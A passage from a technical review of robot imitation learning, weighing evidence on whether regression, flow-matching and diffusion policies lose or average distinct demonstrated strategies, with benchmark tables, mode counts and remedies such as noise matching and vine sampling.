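The encoder may still help in some other way. The 2023 paper reported that average success on the two tasks with human demonstrations fell from 35.3% to 2% without the encoder. Kang couldn't reproduce that drop. Over ten pairs of training runs with the original images, policies with the encoder succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval −7.0 to 13.6).

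## Robot benchmarks where regression does as well as generative policies

ACT may do about as well without its encoder because its demonstrations rarely showed different strategies for the same situation. If other robot datasets are similar, mode averaging may not be what limits behavior-cloned policies, although it motivated much of the work on generative policies.

### Why researchers turned to generative policies

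*Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021) replaced the network that outputs an action with one that assigns an energy to each observation-action pair. The policy takes the action with the lowest energy. Two separate actions can have equally low energy, just as a reward can have two equal peaks, and a tiny change in the observation can switch the chosen action from left to right.

In *Behavior Transformers* (2022), Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues argued that human data contain many modes even when people do the same task, because people have different habits. Their method groups the demonstrated actions into clusters. A transformer predicts the probability of each cluster, the policy samples one, and a second output adds a correction to the cluster's center. A policy cloned with squared-error loss from demonstrations that went left and right around a block predicted the action in the middle.

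Their robot results seemed to confirm the argument. A plain regression network never pushed a block into a target square and never completed a task in a simulated kitchen. The Behavior Transformer pushed both blocks into targets in 71% of trials and completed at least four kitchen tasks in 44%.

But the two policies also had different architectures, and the paper's ablations suggest that this mattered a lot. With only one cluster, the Behavior Transformer becomes ordinary regression with a transformer. That version kept 68% of the full method's performance in the kitchen and 25% in block pushing. When Shafiullah and colleagues kept the clusters but replaced the transformer with a plain network, performance fell to 5% in the kitchen and zero in block pushing.

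*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods on 15 tasks and named the ability to express several modes as a key advantage. It illustrated this ability with Push-T, a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. From one position, the robot could go around the block on either side, and the diffusion policy sometimes went left and sometimes right, keeping to one side within each run. Besides handling modes differently from its competitors, the policy used different networks and predicted whole sequences of actions.

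### The same networks trained both ways

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues removed this difference in *Much Ado About Noising* (2025). They trained three network architectures designed for generative policies, each by both flow matching and regression. For regression, they replaced the noise input with zeros and trained the network to output the action directly. They also fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained model that takes images and language instructions, in both ways.

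Flow matching beat regression by more than 5% on only a few tasks across 28 benchmarks. The table shows results for some of the single-task benchmarks, using each method's best architecture and checkpoint. The Push-T score is the share of the target that the block covers, and the other scores are success rates.

| Task | Policy's input | Regression | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Positions | 95% | 98% |
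| Push-T | Images | 90% | 92% |
| Kitchen, four tasks | Positions | 98% | 100% |
| Transport, skilled demonstrators | Positions | 68% | 88% |
| Transport, skilled demonstrators | Images | 94% | 84% |
| Tool-Hang | Positions | 68% | 86% |
| Tool-Hang | Images | 44% | 78% |

With π0, regression's success rate was within five percentage points of flow matching's on all four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a benchmark with language instructions. On the hardest group, the rates were 78.0% for regression and 81.6% for flow matching.

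Pan and colleagues conclude that generative policies help mainly on tasks that need high precision. Tool-Hang fits this conclusion because it requires very exact positioning and control of contact. Transport fits less well because the advantage of generative policies reverses when the policy works from images.

Architecture often matters more than the choice between regression and flow matching. On Tool-Hang with positions as input, regression scored from 40% to 68% depending on which of the three architectures it used. The number of actions predicted at once also matters, since regression with long action chunks can outperform flow matching with short ones.

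### Searching for separate strategies in a trained policy

The flow policies could have learned several strategies and still scored about the same as regression, so Pan and colleagues sampled their actions at states where several choices should be equally good. In Push-T, they placed the robot on the block's axis of symmetry, and all the sampled trajectories went to the same side. They also sampled actions at the start of the kitchen task, where several tasks could come first, and in Tool-Hang just before insertion, where the demonstrators had paused for varying lengths. In both cases the samples formed a single cluster.

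This disagrees with the Push-T example in *Diffusion Policy*. Chi and colleagues plotted 40 steps of movement, over which a small initial difference can grow as the policy replans, while Pan and colleagues plotted the actions planned from a single observation. The papers also used different generative methods, and neither isolates the cause of the disagreement.

The policy's samples don't necessarily show which strategies were in the demonstrations. If a policy always goes to one side from a position where both sides are equally good, the demonstrations may have contained only one strategy there, or the policy may have collapsed to one of several.

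Pan and colleagues also tested whether averaging would do any harm. At each decision, they drew 64 actions from the flow policy and executed their mean.

| Action executed | Push-T | Kitchen | Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise set to zero | 97% | 99% | 78% |
| One random sample | 97% | 99% | 80% |
| Mean of 64 samples | 95% | 97% | 76% |

If the policy had been choosing between balanced strategies with an obstacle between them, taking the mean should have reduced performance far more. The test is less sensitive to uneven splits, since a policy that strongly favors one side can have a mean that clears the obstacle. The test would also fail to detect a choice between strategies that lasts only a few steps, if a little drift is enough to commit the robot to one of them. It does show that these policies' scores don't depend on keeping distinct actions separate.

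### A demonstrator with no randomness

Pan and colleagues then removed the ambiguity from the data. They ran a trained flow policy on Tool-Hang with its noise fixed at zero, so that it always gave the same action for the same observation, and recorded its successful runs as new demonstrations. Averaged over the three architectures, the results were:

| Demonstrations | Regression | Flow matching | Difference |
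|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 58% | 78% | 20 points |
| Deterministic policy | 64% | 72% | 8 points |

Flow matching still outperforms regression when the data contain no competing actions to average, so multimodality can't explain the whole difference. Pan and colleagues describe the narrowing as slight, but the gap fell from 20 points to 8. Some of flow matching's advantage on human data may therefore come from variation in what people do. The two datasets differ in other ways too, since a flow policy produced one of them and may move more regularly than a person.

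Another comparison, using networks half the size, makes it less likely that the presence of several strategies in the demonstrations explains those 12 points. Pan and colleagues made more demonstrations by adding random delays to a policy's movements, so the same observation could be followed by moving or waiting. If mode averaging were the main problem, these delays should have hurt regression most. At the best checkpoints, flow matching led regression by about 13 points on the delayed data, compared with 17 points on data from the deterministic policy and 25 points on human data.

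One result hints that averaging harms regression. Replacing squared error with absolute error raised regression's average success on Tool-Hang from 51% to 64%, while flow matching rose only from 83% to 87%. Pan and colleagues attribute regression's gain to learning the median action instead of the mean. The median ignores occasional pauses or slips that would shift the mean, but it doesn't help when two strategies are equally common. The benefit isn't general, since absolute error lowered regression's success on the hardest LIBERO tasks from 78.0% to 62.4%.

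### Two rounds of regression match flow matching

To find out what does help on the precise tasks, Pan and colleagues built a policy that keeps the repeated computation of a flow policy but doesn't learn a distribution. They call it the minimal iterative policy (MIP). Its network $\pi$ takes an observation $o$, a draft of the action and a number that marks the stage. Training minimizes two squared errors,

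$$\mathbb E\Big[\|\pi(o,0,0)-a\|^2+\|\pi(o,\;0.9a+0.1z,\;0.9)-a\|^2\Big],$$

where $a$ is the demonstrated action and $z$ is Gaussian noise. The network learns to predict the action from the observation alone, and also to restore it from a slightly noisy copy. When the policy acts, it uses no noise. It makes a first prediction $\hat a_0=\pi(o,0,0)$ and then refines it to $\pi(o,0.9\hat a_0,0.9)$.

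On Tool-Hang, MIP succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as flow matching, with two passes through the network instead of nine. Removing either the noise or the second pass lowered success to 54%. Success fell to 42% when training no longer compared the first prediction with the demonstrated action.

MIP would fail in the driving example. When half the drivers aim for −1 and half for +1, the best first prediction is 0. The second pass takes this 0 as its draft. Because 0 is equally far from both groups, the best output is 0 again, and the car hits the obstacle. Since MIP matches flow matching on the robot benchmarks despite this weakness, success there probably doesn't depend on choosing between evenly balanced strategies.

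It is less clear why refinement helps. Regression, MIP and flow matching had similar errors on held-out demonstrations, so reproducing the experts more accurately doesn't explain why some policies did better. Pan and colleagues moved the robot slightly off the demonstrated path and compared each predicted action with combinations of the experts' actions in nearby states. Flow matching and MIP stayed closer to those combinations than regression did. The noise in training probably helps by preparing the second pass for errors in the first, but Pan and colleagues don't explain why the refined actions stay closer to the experts'.

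### Counting modes in the demonstrations

A trained policy can lose a strategy that its demonstrations contain, so a direct answer has to come from the data. The difficulty is that two people almost never pass through exactly the same state. Datres and colleagues therefore compare what different demonstrators did in similar states:

1. Pick a recorded state, and find the closest state in each of the other demonstrations of the same task.
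2. Keep the states within a fixed radius, and take the action chunk that follows each one.
3. Reduce each chunk to two numbers that capture most of the variation among the chunks.
4. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the states and reduced chunks together, then compute the distribution of chunks that it predicts for the exact state picked in step 1. This corrects for differences in action that are due only to differences in state.
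5. Count the peaks of that distribution, ignoring any with less than 2.5% of the probability.

The reported figure is the average count over about 1,000 recorded states. On the navigation tasks, where the true numbers of routes are 2, 4, 16 and 16, the method gave 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. This test was easy because it used only the starts of the demonstrations, where the policy has not yet taken a particular route.

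| Dataset | Average modes, next 10 actions | Average modes, next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Block pushing | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 |

The estimated number of peaks is close to one for every simulated benchmark, including the three that researchers had used to demonstrate multimodal policies. The exception is tissue grasping, where regression failed every trial. Its estimate rises with chunk length, probably because movements toward the two sides of the marked region look alike at first. With chunks of 30 actions, the estimate exceeds two, the number of strategies the researchers deliberately recorded, so the method sometimes overcounts.

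LIBERO's count is low partly because the policy receives an instruction. The method compares only demonstrations with the same instruction, and that instruction already specifies what the robot should do, much as Codevilla and colleagues' commands specified which way a car should turn.

Policy scores from the same study only partly match the mode counts. On block pushing, regression achieved 1.99 of 2 goals, while flow matching achieved 1.61 at its best checkpoint. But on Meta-World, a collection of 50 manipulation tasks, regression succeeded 58% of the time, flow matching 34%, and a policy with latent codes 74%. Meta-World averaged only 1.04 modes, so mode averaging is unlikely to explain why regression trailed the latent-code policy by 16 points. Generative training can evidently help or hurt for reasons unrelated to the number of strategies.

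### Few modes per state, several strategies per dataset

The average number of modes per state can be near one even when demonstrators follow different strategies. Suppose half the drivers go left and half go right, each recorded drive has 100 steps, and the two groups occupy the same positions for the first seven. There are two modes in 7% of the states and one in the rest, so the average is 1.07, the same as the Push-T estimate. A regression policy that averages the left and right actions during those seven steps may never recover.

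The kitchen data show the same pattern in practice. People recorded 566 demonstrations, each with four of seven tasks, in various orders. Shafiullah and colleagues measured an entropy of 2.96 for the task sequences. That is equivalent to about eight equally common sequences if the unit is bits, or about nineteen if it is nats. Yet the next 10 actions have only 1.14 modes on average. Once the arm is moving toward the kettle, its next few movements are clear, so the choice of task is open only briefly. Datres and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity may be concentrated at the start and at branching states. Reporting the mode counts for those states separately would show whether it is.

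The count can also be low because the data are sparse. With a radius of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the kitchen estimate falls to 1.000 for both chunk lengths. A kitchen state has 30 numbers, so a small neighborhood may contain too few demonstrations to reveal a second strategy. The estimates are still only 1.11 and 1.15 with a radius of 1.0, so the low count doesn't depend entirely on the radius.

Pan and colleagues propose that regression does well on data that look multimodal because the data are sparse. If one demonstrator went left from a position and another went right from a slightly different position, a regression network can fit both by switching sharply between them. It averages the two actions only if it treats the positions as the same. They expect flow policies to behave the same way, since both are trained on only one action for almost every observation. In their toy example, where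 the same state did have two demonstrated actions, flow matching learned both and regression predicted an action between them.

### Success rates and variety are separate measurements

A benchmark score doesn't show that a policy has lost a strategy if the remaining one works. The flow policy that always went to one side of the Push-T block still scored 97%. In tissue grasping, a policy that used only one side succeeded as often as one that used both.

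Counting the strategies that appear over many episodes is not enough either. Pan and colleagues ran each kitchen policy 1,000 times and found that regression completed the tasks in about as many different orders as flow matching did. Datres and colleagues measured 3.43 bits of entropy in the order of kitchen tasks for regression and 3.08 bits for flow matching. In block pushing, regression used both orders almost equally (0.98 bits), whereas flow matching used only one by the end of training.

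A regression policy has no randomness, so this variety must come from differences between episodes, such as where the objects and the arm start. In Shafiullah and colleagues' kitchen tests, even a policy that copied the action from the most similar recorded state had a task entropy of 2.12, not far below the Behavior Transformer's 2.47. Such a policy may begin with the kettle from one starting position and the microwave from another, but it follows the same plan each time it starts from the same position.

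When something blocks the planned route, a policy that has learned two strategies for the same observation can sample again and may find the other one, while a deterministic policy repeats the same action until the observation changes. Restarting a policy many times from one fixed state would directly measure its ability to find the other strategy. The navigation experiments did this with known routes, and regression completed none of them.

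## Diffusion policies that keep one strategy from balanced data

Pan and colleagues' one-sided flow policy on Push-T may have lost a second strategy in training, or it may never have had one to learn. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ruled out the second explanation for their diffusion policies by giving both strategies equal weight in every training batch, and most of the policies still used only one strategy.

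### How a diffusion policy turns noise into actions

Chi and colleagues train a diffusion policy by spoiling demonstrated actions and having a network repair them. Training takes an action chunk $a$ recorded at observation $o$, adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ at a random strength $\sigma$, and minimizes the squared error of the network's guess at the noise:

$$\mathbb E\,\big\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(o,\;a+\sigma\varepsilon,\;\sigma)\big\|^2.$$

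Predicting the noise also predicts the clean action, because subtracting one from the noisy input gives the other. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps, usually adding some fresh noise each time. Different starting noise can therefore lead to different strategies. Chi and colleagues note that minimizing this loss also minimizes a bound on the forward KL between the data and the policy's samples.

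Squared error still produces averages in a diffusion policy, but separately at each noise level. If we ignore the scatter of the drivers who aim for −1 and +1, the best prediction of the clean action from a noisy action $x$ at noise level $\sigma$ is $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$. For $x=0.5$, this is 0.06 at $\sigma=3$, 0.46 at $\sigma=1$ and 0.96 at $\sigma=0.5$.

At high noise, the correct prediction is close to the middle of the obstacle. This is harmless because many denoising steps remain. Once $\sigma$ falls below 1, the noisy actions form two groups instead of one, and the predictions move each sample toward the side it is already on.

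### Collapse with mirrored demonstrations

In Zhang and colleagues' version of Push-T, the block starts half a turn away from its target, so the robot can rotate it clockwise or counterclockwise. The paper lists 43% of the demonstrations in one direction and 57% in the other, but half of every training batch was the mirror image of the other half, so the two directions were equally represented in each batch.

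Zhang and colleagues trained ten policies with different random seeds and ran each 50 times from the same starting position. On average, a policy used its preferred direction in 97.6% of runs, and eight of the ten never used the other direction. The preferred direction varied from seed to seed, so the task didn't favor either one.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the trained networks with an exact denoiser. For a finite set of recorded chunks, the best prediction is the average of the chunks, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the noisy input. They computed this average from the expert chunks for the tested observation. With the same sampling steps, the exact denoiser produced both directions about equally often.

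Starting from the same 256 noise samples, the exact denoiser generated actions closest to 174 different expert chunks, while the trained networks' actions were closest to only 2.6 on average. The data and the sampler were therefore good enough to keep both strategies. So was the loss, because the exact denoiser minimizes it at that observation, but the trained networks had not reached that minimum.

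### How a weak response becomes a one-sided policy

Zhang and colleagues looked for where the networks went wrong by moving the noisy input along the line between the centers of the two strategies and measuring how far the predicted action moved. At the noise level where the strategies begin to separate, the exact denoiser's prediction moved by 4.29 and the trained network's by only 0.24. The network was still predicting nearly the same average for every input when it should have been moving different inputs toward different strategies.

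This can produce mode collapse rather than mode averaging, as a small calculation with the drivers shows. Suppose a network at first ignores its noisy input and always predicts 0.2, a slight error toward the right. It predicts correctly only once the noise has fallen to some level $\sigma_0$. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, the samples at that point have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of $\sigma_0$. Each then moves to −1 or +1, whichever is on its side of zero.

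| Noise level $\sigma_0$ where correct predictions begin | Share of cars going right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

The same small error has little effect if the network responds early, but it determines which way almost every car goes if the network responds late. With another seed, the error might be −0.2 and nearly every car would go left. If the network never responded, all the cars would head for 0.2 and hit the obstacle.

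Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak response to how training pairs actions with noise. Each action chunk gets a fresh random noise sample, so similar noisy inputs can come from either strategy. They argue that this problem is worse for robots than for images, because action chunks have far fewer dimensions and lie close together, so the strategies overlap over a wide range of noise levels. The network has to learn a sharp separation from examples that often contradict each other, and small random differences in training can make it favor one strategy.

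The measured response fits this account, but collapse from another cause could also produce a flat response. Changing only the pairing is a better test.

### Matching noise to actions

Zhang and colleagues' method changes only which noise sample is paired with which action chunk. For each batch, it draws as many noise samples as there are action chunks and rescales the chunks to match the noise. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure for one-to-one assignment, then finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. The method needs no strategy labels, and the policy generates actions by the same procedure as before.

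For the drivers, the closest pairing gives negative noise to left-going actions and positive noise to right-going ones. Adding the noise pushes the two groups further apart, so the sign of the noisy input identifies the strategy at every noise level. The separation is only partial in practice because real action chunks contain many numbers and batches are small. On Push-T, the response rose from 0.24 to 1.93, which is about 45% of the exact denoiser's response.

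The tests covered five simulated tasks and two on a humanoid robot. Place Shoe and Rotate QR Code have four strategies each, and the other tasks have two. The table shows how often each policy used its least-used strategy. The task score is the success rate, except in Push-T, where it is the share of the target covered.

| Task | Least-used strategy, random pairing | Least-used strategy, matched | Task score, random pairing | Task score, matched |
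|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2.4% | 35.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack Blocks | 3.3% | 20.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place Bread | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Place Shoe | 0% | 16.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Rotate QR Code | 0% | 11.1% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Fruit-to-Plate (humanoid) | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can-to-Bin (humanoid) | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

Matching helped preserve the mix of strategies on every task, so the pairing affects which ones the policy keeps. But it rarely restored an even split, and the success rate fell on five of the seven tasks. The humanoid results come from one training run per method and at most 20 trials, so a drop of 15 percentage points amounts to at most three trials.

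Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores on the four-strategy tasks mainly to the recovered strategies, which the policies performed less well. The recovered strategy succeeded 86% of the time in Place Shoe and 40% in Rotate QR Code, though the 40% is based on only about five attempts.

When matching starts also affects coverage and balance. On Push-T, matching from the start of training kept the balance but lowered coverage to 90.3%. Starting at epoch 100 instead of 50 kept coverage high, but the preferred direction's share rose from 65% to 77%. Zhang and colleagues therefore wait until the task score reaches 60% and require every strategy to still appear at that point.

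One possible reason for the early disadvantage is that the matching runs across a whole batch, which mixes observations. For observations where every demonstrator goes right, the network trains mostly on noise that the matching pairs with going right, but when it acts it can receive any noise. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

### One recorded action per observation

In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues look for the cause in how researchers record demonstrations. The dataset pairs each of the robot's observations with the action the demonstrator took next. Camera images and continuous positions almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every observation has only one recorded action.

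As Pan and colleagues suggested, a network can fit such data by switching sharply between strategies at neighboring positions. The recordings can't show whether the demonstrators switched in the same way or chose freely at each position. A network that memorizes one action per position has only one strategy at each position.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, found direct evidence of memorization. They trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. When they put the cup between those places, the robot repeated one of the nearest demonstrations almost exactly instead of blending them. It also replayed a recorded movement when it was shown a picture of a cat or a dog. On small datasets, the diffusion policy performed about as well as a lookup table that finds the most similar recorded observation and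 replays its actions.

Chew Chia and colleagues work out what memorization implies. Let $\pi_E$ be the demonstrator's distribution of actions at some observation, $\pi$ the policy's, and $\hat P_k$ the $k$ actions recorded there, each with equal weight. If $W$ is the earth mover's distance, the triangle inequality gives

$$W(\pi,\pi_E)\;\le\;W(\pi,\hat P_k)+W(\hat P_k,\pi_E).$$

When the policy memorizes, the first term on the right is small and the policy's error almost equals the second term. The second term depends only on the data, so training longer on the same recordings can't reduce it. For the drivers at −1 and +1, it is 1 with one recorded action ($k=1$), because half the probability is two units from where it should be. It averages about 0.25 for ten recorded actions and 0.08 for a hundred.

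### The same number of samples, recorded differently

To test this, Chew Chia and colleagues built an artificial task in which each observation and each action is a list of 16 numbers. Only one number in the observation matters. It determines four separate intervals, and an action is valid if its first number falls in any of them. The demonstrator uses all four intervals equally and picks the action's other 15 numbers at random. A new action would almost never match a recorded one on all 16 numbers, so copying is easy to detect.

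The three datasets each had 1,000 samples, divided into 1,000 observations with one action each, 100 observations with 10 actions each, or 10 observations with 100 actions each. All three policies largely reproduced recorded actions. At each training observation, the policy trained on one action per observation used one mode, while the policy trained on 100 used all four evenly. Drawing 100 samples instead of 10 from the one-action policy revealed almost no additional modes.

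On new observations too, the policies with 10 or 100 actions per observation stayed closer to the demonstrator than the one-action policy did, even though one of them was trained on only 10 observations. Their four modes blurred as the new observations got further from the training ones, while the one-action policy concentrated on a single point at any distance. Because its draws were nearly identical, they tended to be invalid together. At 58% of new observations, fewer than 15 of its 1,000 draws were valid, which happened at under 1% for the other two policies.

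With 100,000 samples, the one-action policy matched the others in variety and in closeness to the demonstrator, and it had almost stopped copying. Observations were now dense enough for the network to learn from neighboring ones jointly. Repeated recording therefore helps when data are sparse. Chew Chia and colleagues believe most robot datasets are sparse, but they leave open whether this is also true of the data for the largest robot models.

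### Asking the demonstrator again from the same state

Chew Chia and colleagues then applied the idea to a simulated robot that unloads four boxes from a truck with a suction gripper. The demonstrator is a planning program that considers the possible grasps in random order. At each time step, with a probability of 10%, they used it to generate ten separate plans from the same state, a method they call vine sampling. The vine-sampling dataset contained only these plans, while the comparison dataset paired every time step with the one action that followed. Each dataset had 370,000 samples.

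In one example state, ten samples from the vine policy reached three of the four grasps shown in the paper, while all ten from the ordinary policy approached the same one. Across many states, the vine policy's actions were also closer to the demonstrator's. This comparison slightly favors the vine policy, because the vine data and the reference actions were both plans, while the ordinary data recorded the robot's executed movements.

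Collecting one episode with vine sampling took 55 seconds on a 96-core computer, compared with 1.8 seconds for the ordinary method. Vine sampling also requires a demonstrator that can restart from exactly the same state. A planner can do this without moving anything, but a person operating a robot needs the scene reset each time, which is practical mainly in simulation.

Asking one demonstrator again also shows only how much that demonstrator varies. If one driver always passes on the left and another always passes on the right, asking either of them ten times gives the same strategy ten times. A researcher would have to repeat the question with both drivers to see both strategies.

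### Do the two explanations conflict?

Memorization and random pairing can both leave a policy with one strategy per observation, but they predict different things about when this happens.

If memorization is responsible, the recorded action determines the strategy, so retraining with a new seed should give the same strategy at the same training observation. In Push-T, however, policies trained on the same demonstrations with different seeds went in different directions. The tested observation also had many recorded actions covering both directions, so a network that had memorized all of them would have used both.

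Random pairing isn't enough to cause collapse by itself. Chew Chia and colleagues used ordinary random pairing in the artificial task, and their policy with 100 recorded actions per observation kept all four modes. Those modes were close together, which should have made the overlap worse. The experiments differ in their networks, tasks and length of training, and neither paper shows which difference matters.

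The explanations are compatible if they apply to different observations. When many demonstrations share a starting state, a network can fail to separate their strategies. Its actions then barely depend on the noise, and the smoothness bound of Datres and colleagues implies that such a flat map from noise to actions can't reach two well-separated modes. When an observation occurs only once, a network that has memorized its single action will produce that action from any noise, regardless of how training paired noise with actions.

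The remedies should therefore help with different problems. Matching can't supply a strategy that nobody recorded, and repeated queries may not help a network that already ignores half of its training data at a state. Neither paper tests this by combining the two on one task.

### When a lost strategy matters

The randomly paired policy for Place Shoe never used one of the four strategies and still succeeded every time. Losing a strategy matters when something blocks the remaining routes. *Learning Multimodal Behaviors from Scratch with Diffusion Policy Gradient* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with four-legged robots that learned to cross mazes by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. The method groups successful paths into clusters and improves each cluster separately, so the most rewarding path doesn't displace the others. It also gives the policy a label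 for each cluster, which a simple planner can use to select a different route.

When new obstacles appeared in the maze, the planner switched routes whenever the robot had stood still for ten steps. The robot reached the goal in every trial, while six other methods succeeded in 0% to 50% of trials. Several of those methods had reached the goal in nearly every trial of some unblocked mazes. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learning several routes, because only the new method had a planner to detect when the robot was stuck, although such a planner is of little use to a policy with one route.

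Losing a strategy also limits search. In best-of-N search, the policy proposes $N$ actions, and a simulator or a learned value estimate picks the best. If the best strategy has a 35% share of the policy's samples, ten proposals include it 98.7% of the time. This falls to 18% with a 2% share and to zero with no share.

On truck unloading, best-of-10 search succeeded much more often and moved more boxes per hour with the vine policy than with the ordinary policy. Increasing the ordinary policy's proposals to 100 improved its results, but they remained far below the vine policy's. Stopping the ordinary policy's training early kept more variety and improved the search, but its choices resembled the demonstrator's less closely than the vine policy's did.

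Chew Chia and colleagues also used the search results as new training data over several rounds. The vine policy became faster, though its success rate fell slightly in later rounds. The ordinary policy succeeded more often but barely got faster, because searching among similar proposals rarely finds a much better one.

Reinforcement learning after cloning has the same weakness, since a policy usually improves by trying actions and repeating the ones that work. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, define coverage for this purpose. A policy $\pi$ covers the demonstrator $\pi_E$ with parameter $\gamma>0$ if, in every state,

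$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\ge\;\gamma\,\pi_E(a\mid s)\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

Finding one of the demonstrator's actions can then take up to $1/\gamma$ times as many samples as it would from the demonstrator. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, with too few demonstrations, standard cloning misses a necessary action at least half the time on some tasks. After such a miss, further practice with the cloned policy cannot lead to a nearly optimal one, because the cloned policy never tries that action.

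Wagenmaker and colleagues address this by making the policy less certain where it has little data. Suppose a state has two possible actions, left and right, and the only recording there goes right. Cloning gives right a probability of 100%. Averaging over all the demonstrator policies that could have produced the recording gives right two thirds and left one third. If there are ten recordings and all go right, left still gets one twelfth. They prove that mixing a little of this distribution into the clone provides coverage without materially worsening the guarantee on the clone's initial performance.

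For continuous actions, they approximate it by adding Gaussian noise to the recorded actions, with more noise where separately trained networks disagree. This made later reinforcement learning more effective on several robot tasks. But adding noise to actions near +1 can't easily produce a strategy at −1 without also producing actions that hit the obstacle between them. On truck unloading, Chew Chia and colleagues found that the method added only a little variety and made the policy fail much more often when it ran without search. They used the method's default settings, so tuning might have helped.

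Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TMRL*, add noise to the observation. A policy given a noisy observation can't distinguish it from similar ones, so it learns the actions recorded for all of them. In effect, it has several actions per observation without new demonstrations. These actions are complete movements, which avoids the jitter that random noise on actions can cause, but a movement that suits a similar observation may not suit the current one.

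Hong and colleagues therefore train the policy at every level of blur and let reinforcement learning choose the level at each moment. The robot can explore broadly when its usual action isn't working and return to a sharp observation when it needs precision. Methods that only choose the diffusion policy's starting noise can't explore this broadly, because they select only among actions the policy already produces. On real manipulation tasks, the robot improved within an hour of practice, while the comparison method hardly ever succeeded.
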